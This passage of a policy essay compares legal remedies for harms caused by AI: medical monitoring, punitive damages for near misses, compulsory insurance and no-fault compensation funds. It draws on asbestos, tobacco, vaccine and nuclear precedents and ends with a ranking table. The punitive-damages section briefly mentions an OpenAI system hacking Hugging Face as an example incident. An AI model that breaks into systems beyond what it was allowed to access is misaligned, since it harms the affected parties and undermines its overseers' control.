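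American courts disagree about whether people who have been exposed to a hazard but are not ill can claim the cost of medical tests. In 1987 New Jersey's highest court upheld about $8.2 million for testing residents whose wells a town landfill had polluted. Ten years later the US Supreme Court refused a lump sum for testing to Michael Buckley, a railway pipefitter who had worked in clouds of asbestos dust but was not ill. The majority feared that tens of millions of Americans could make similar claims and use up money that sick people would need. State courts have split over the same request from healthy long-term Marlboro smokers, who asked Philip Morris to pay for chest scans. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed the claim in 2009, while New York's rejected it in 2013. A jury found against the Massachusetts smokers in 2016.

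For AI, the closest use of monitoring would be to detect loss of skill. A hospital could ask the supplier of a diagnostic tool to pay for yearly tests of its doctors working without the tool, which would detect a decline before patients suffered. Courts would first have to accept that a weakened ability justifies paying for tests, and few have been asked. Monitoring would not help a rejected job applicant or the victim of a sudden attack. It also needs good evidence that the exposure is dangerous, so it could not have helped asbestos workers much before 1930.

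### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

No firm can pay for a disaster that costs far more than the firm is worth. In 2024 Weil proposed collecting some of the money beforehand through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. Courts would award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that revealed a risk of something much worse. Claimants usually have to prove malice or recklessness to get punitive damages, but under his proposal they would not.

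Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $1 billion. Suppose also that its maker can expect ten smaller accidents of the same type. The maker would then owe $100 million in punitive damages for each accident, on top of, say, $5 million in compensation. Over the ten accidents the punitive damages would total the full $1 billion, so the maker would have reason to spend up to that much on removing the danger.

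The award in this example is 20 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, which would limit this one to about $45 million. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, and almost everyone a catastrophe would hurt is outside the case. The court did uphold $10 million in punitive damages on a $19,000 loss in 1993, but partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the claimant itself far more.

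The probability is also a guess. Each accident costs the maker $1 billion if the jury believes an expert who puts the chance at 1 in 100, but $10 million if it believes one who says 1 in 10,000. Under the proposal, liability therefore loses one advantage that Weil sees in it, because the jury has to settle any disagreement about the risk before it can set the award.

Weil's proposal also depends on someone suing. The OpenAI system's hack of Hugging Face is the kind of incident he has in mind, but Hugging Face would have to bring a claim and refuse to settle. No court appears to have made an award on this basis.

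### Compulsory insurance

Requiring insurance helps when the responsible firm has no money or no longer exists. Britain has required employers to insure against their workers' injuries since 1972. A worker who falls ill decades later can claim on the old policy even if the employer has closed, as long as someone can find it. Britain set up a mesothelioma fund in 2014 because many people could not find a policy to claim on.

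American owners of nuclear reactors must each carry $500 million of insurance, and a shared pool behind it brings the total to about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. In return for the insurance, the law caps what victims can collect from the industry, so they would depend on Congress for any damages above the cap.

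AI developers could be required to insure only if insurers would sell them cover, and insurers have begun to exclude AI. Since January, American insurers have had standard forms for removing generative AI from general liability policies (Recamara, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*). By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). Most policies don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

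The exclusions suggest that many insurers cannot yet price these risks well enough to want to cover them. If a government made insurance compulsory now, it might repeat what happened in the United States in the 1980s, when the law required hazardous waste cover that hardly anyone sold. The first premiums would probably depend on a developer's revenue or number of users, not on how carefully it tests its models, so they would not reward care.

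A refusal to insure can still be a useful warning. American and Canadian insurers had stopped covering asbestos workers by 1918, and the makers carried on. If the law had required insurance for those workers, the makers might have had to control the dust or shut down. But compulsory insurance pays only when someone has a valid claim, so it would do little about harms that show up only in statistics.

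Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the public worse off unless it prevents enough accidents to make up for the cost of overlapping insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance. If a developer's insurer covers the same injuries, customers pay for both policies, one of them through higher prices for AI products. Health insurers can sometimes reclaim their costs from the liability insurer, which reduces the overlap but adds legal fees.

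### Funds that pay without a lawsuit

A no-fault fund pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several American makers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which opened in 1988. A tax on each dose funds the program, at 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a petitioner's injury matches the table, the vaccine is presumed to have caused it. The 1986 law limited awards to $250,000 for a death and the same for pain and suffering. A petitioner who rejects the result can sue the maker, but since 2011 cannot claim that the vaccine's design was defective.

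The US vaccine injury compensation programme has paid out more than $5 billion, but slowly. Congress meant cases to take about 240 days, but in 2014 the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit agency, found that claims filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Disputes over causation caused much of the delay. More than 5,000 families claimed that vaccines had caused their children's autism, and the programme's judges took until 2010 to reject the test cases.

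Writing such a table for AI would be hard, because AI causes no distinctive injury. A levy of ten cents a year on each of 700 million chatbot users would raise $70 million a year, enough for 280 payments of $250,000. About 63,000 people in a group that size die by suicide each year anyway. If the fund accepted claims for even one in a hundred of those deaths, it could pay fewer than half of them.

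A fund would work better for people who cannot name the responsible firm, such as victims of fraud committed with a downloadable model. The European Union directive lets countries set up such funds for injuries it covers when nobody can be held liable or the responsible firm is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Slovakia decided not to set one up, according to Wolf Theiss. A flat levy to pay for a fund would charge careful and careless developers the same. This is less of a problem for vaccines, which regulators test before sale, than it would be for AI models that need no licence. A fund that replaced lawsuits would also end the disclosure of company documents that lawsuits can force.

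### Which would have saved the most time

Nobody can rerun the older cases under different rules, so the order below is a judgement based on where the years went.

| Rank | Remedy | Delay it might have removed | AI harm it would help with most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records and forced disclosure | Most of the 15 years between the expert's report on Horizon and the ruling; much of the 39 years before the tobacco papers came out | Deaths and injuries soon after use; biased hiring |
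| 2 | Easier proof and later time limits | Perhaps 30 years for asbestos insulators after the mid-1930s | Injuries from complex systems |
| 3 | No-fault funds | About 40 years for some factory workers, whom the British scheme of 1931 paid long before *Borel* | Untraceable misuse |
| 4 | Medical monitoring | Some of the years between a known exposure and the illness | Loss of skill |
| 5 | Compulsory insurance | Little before the first win, more for victims of bankrupt firms | Harm by small developers |
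| 6 | Punitive damages for near misses | None | Sudden catastrophe |

Disclosure ranks first because it would have helped in the most cases and because records can also clear a firm that did nothing wrong. Someone who cares mainly about asbestos would rank easier proof first. Funds can pay early, but they rank third because the British asbestos scheme covered few workers and paid little. Near-miss damages rank last because the older products caused harm gradually. This ranking therefore cannot measure how useful such damages would be against a single disaster.
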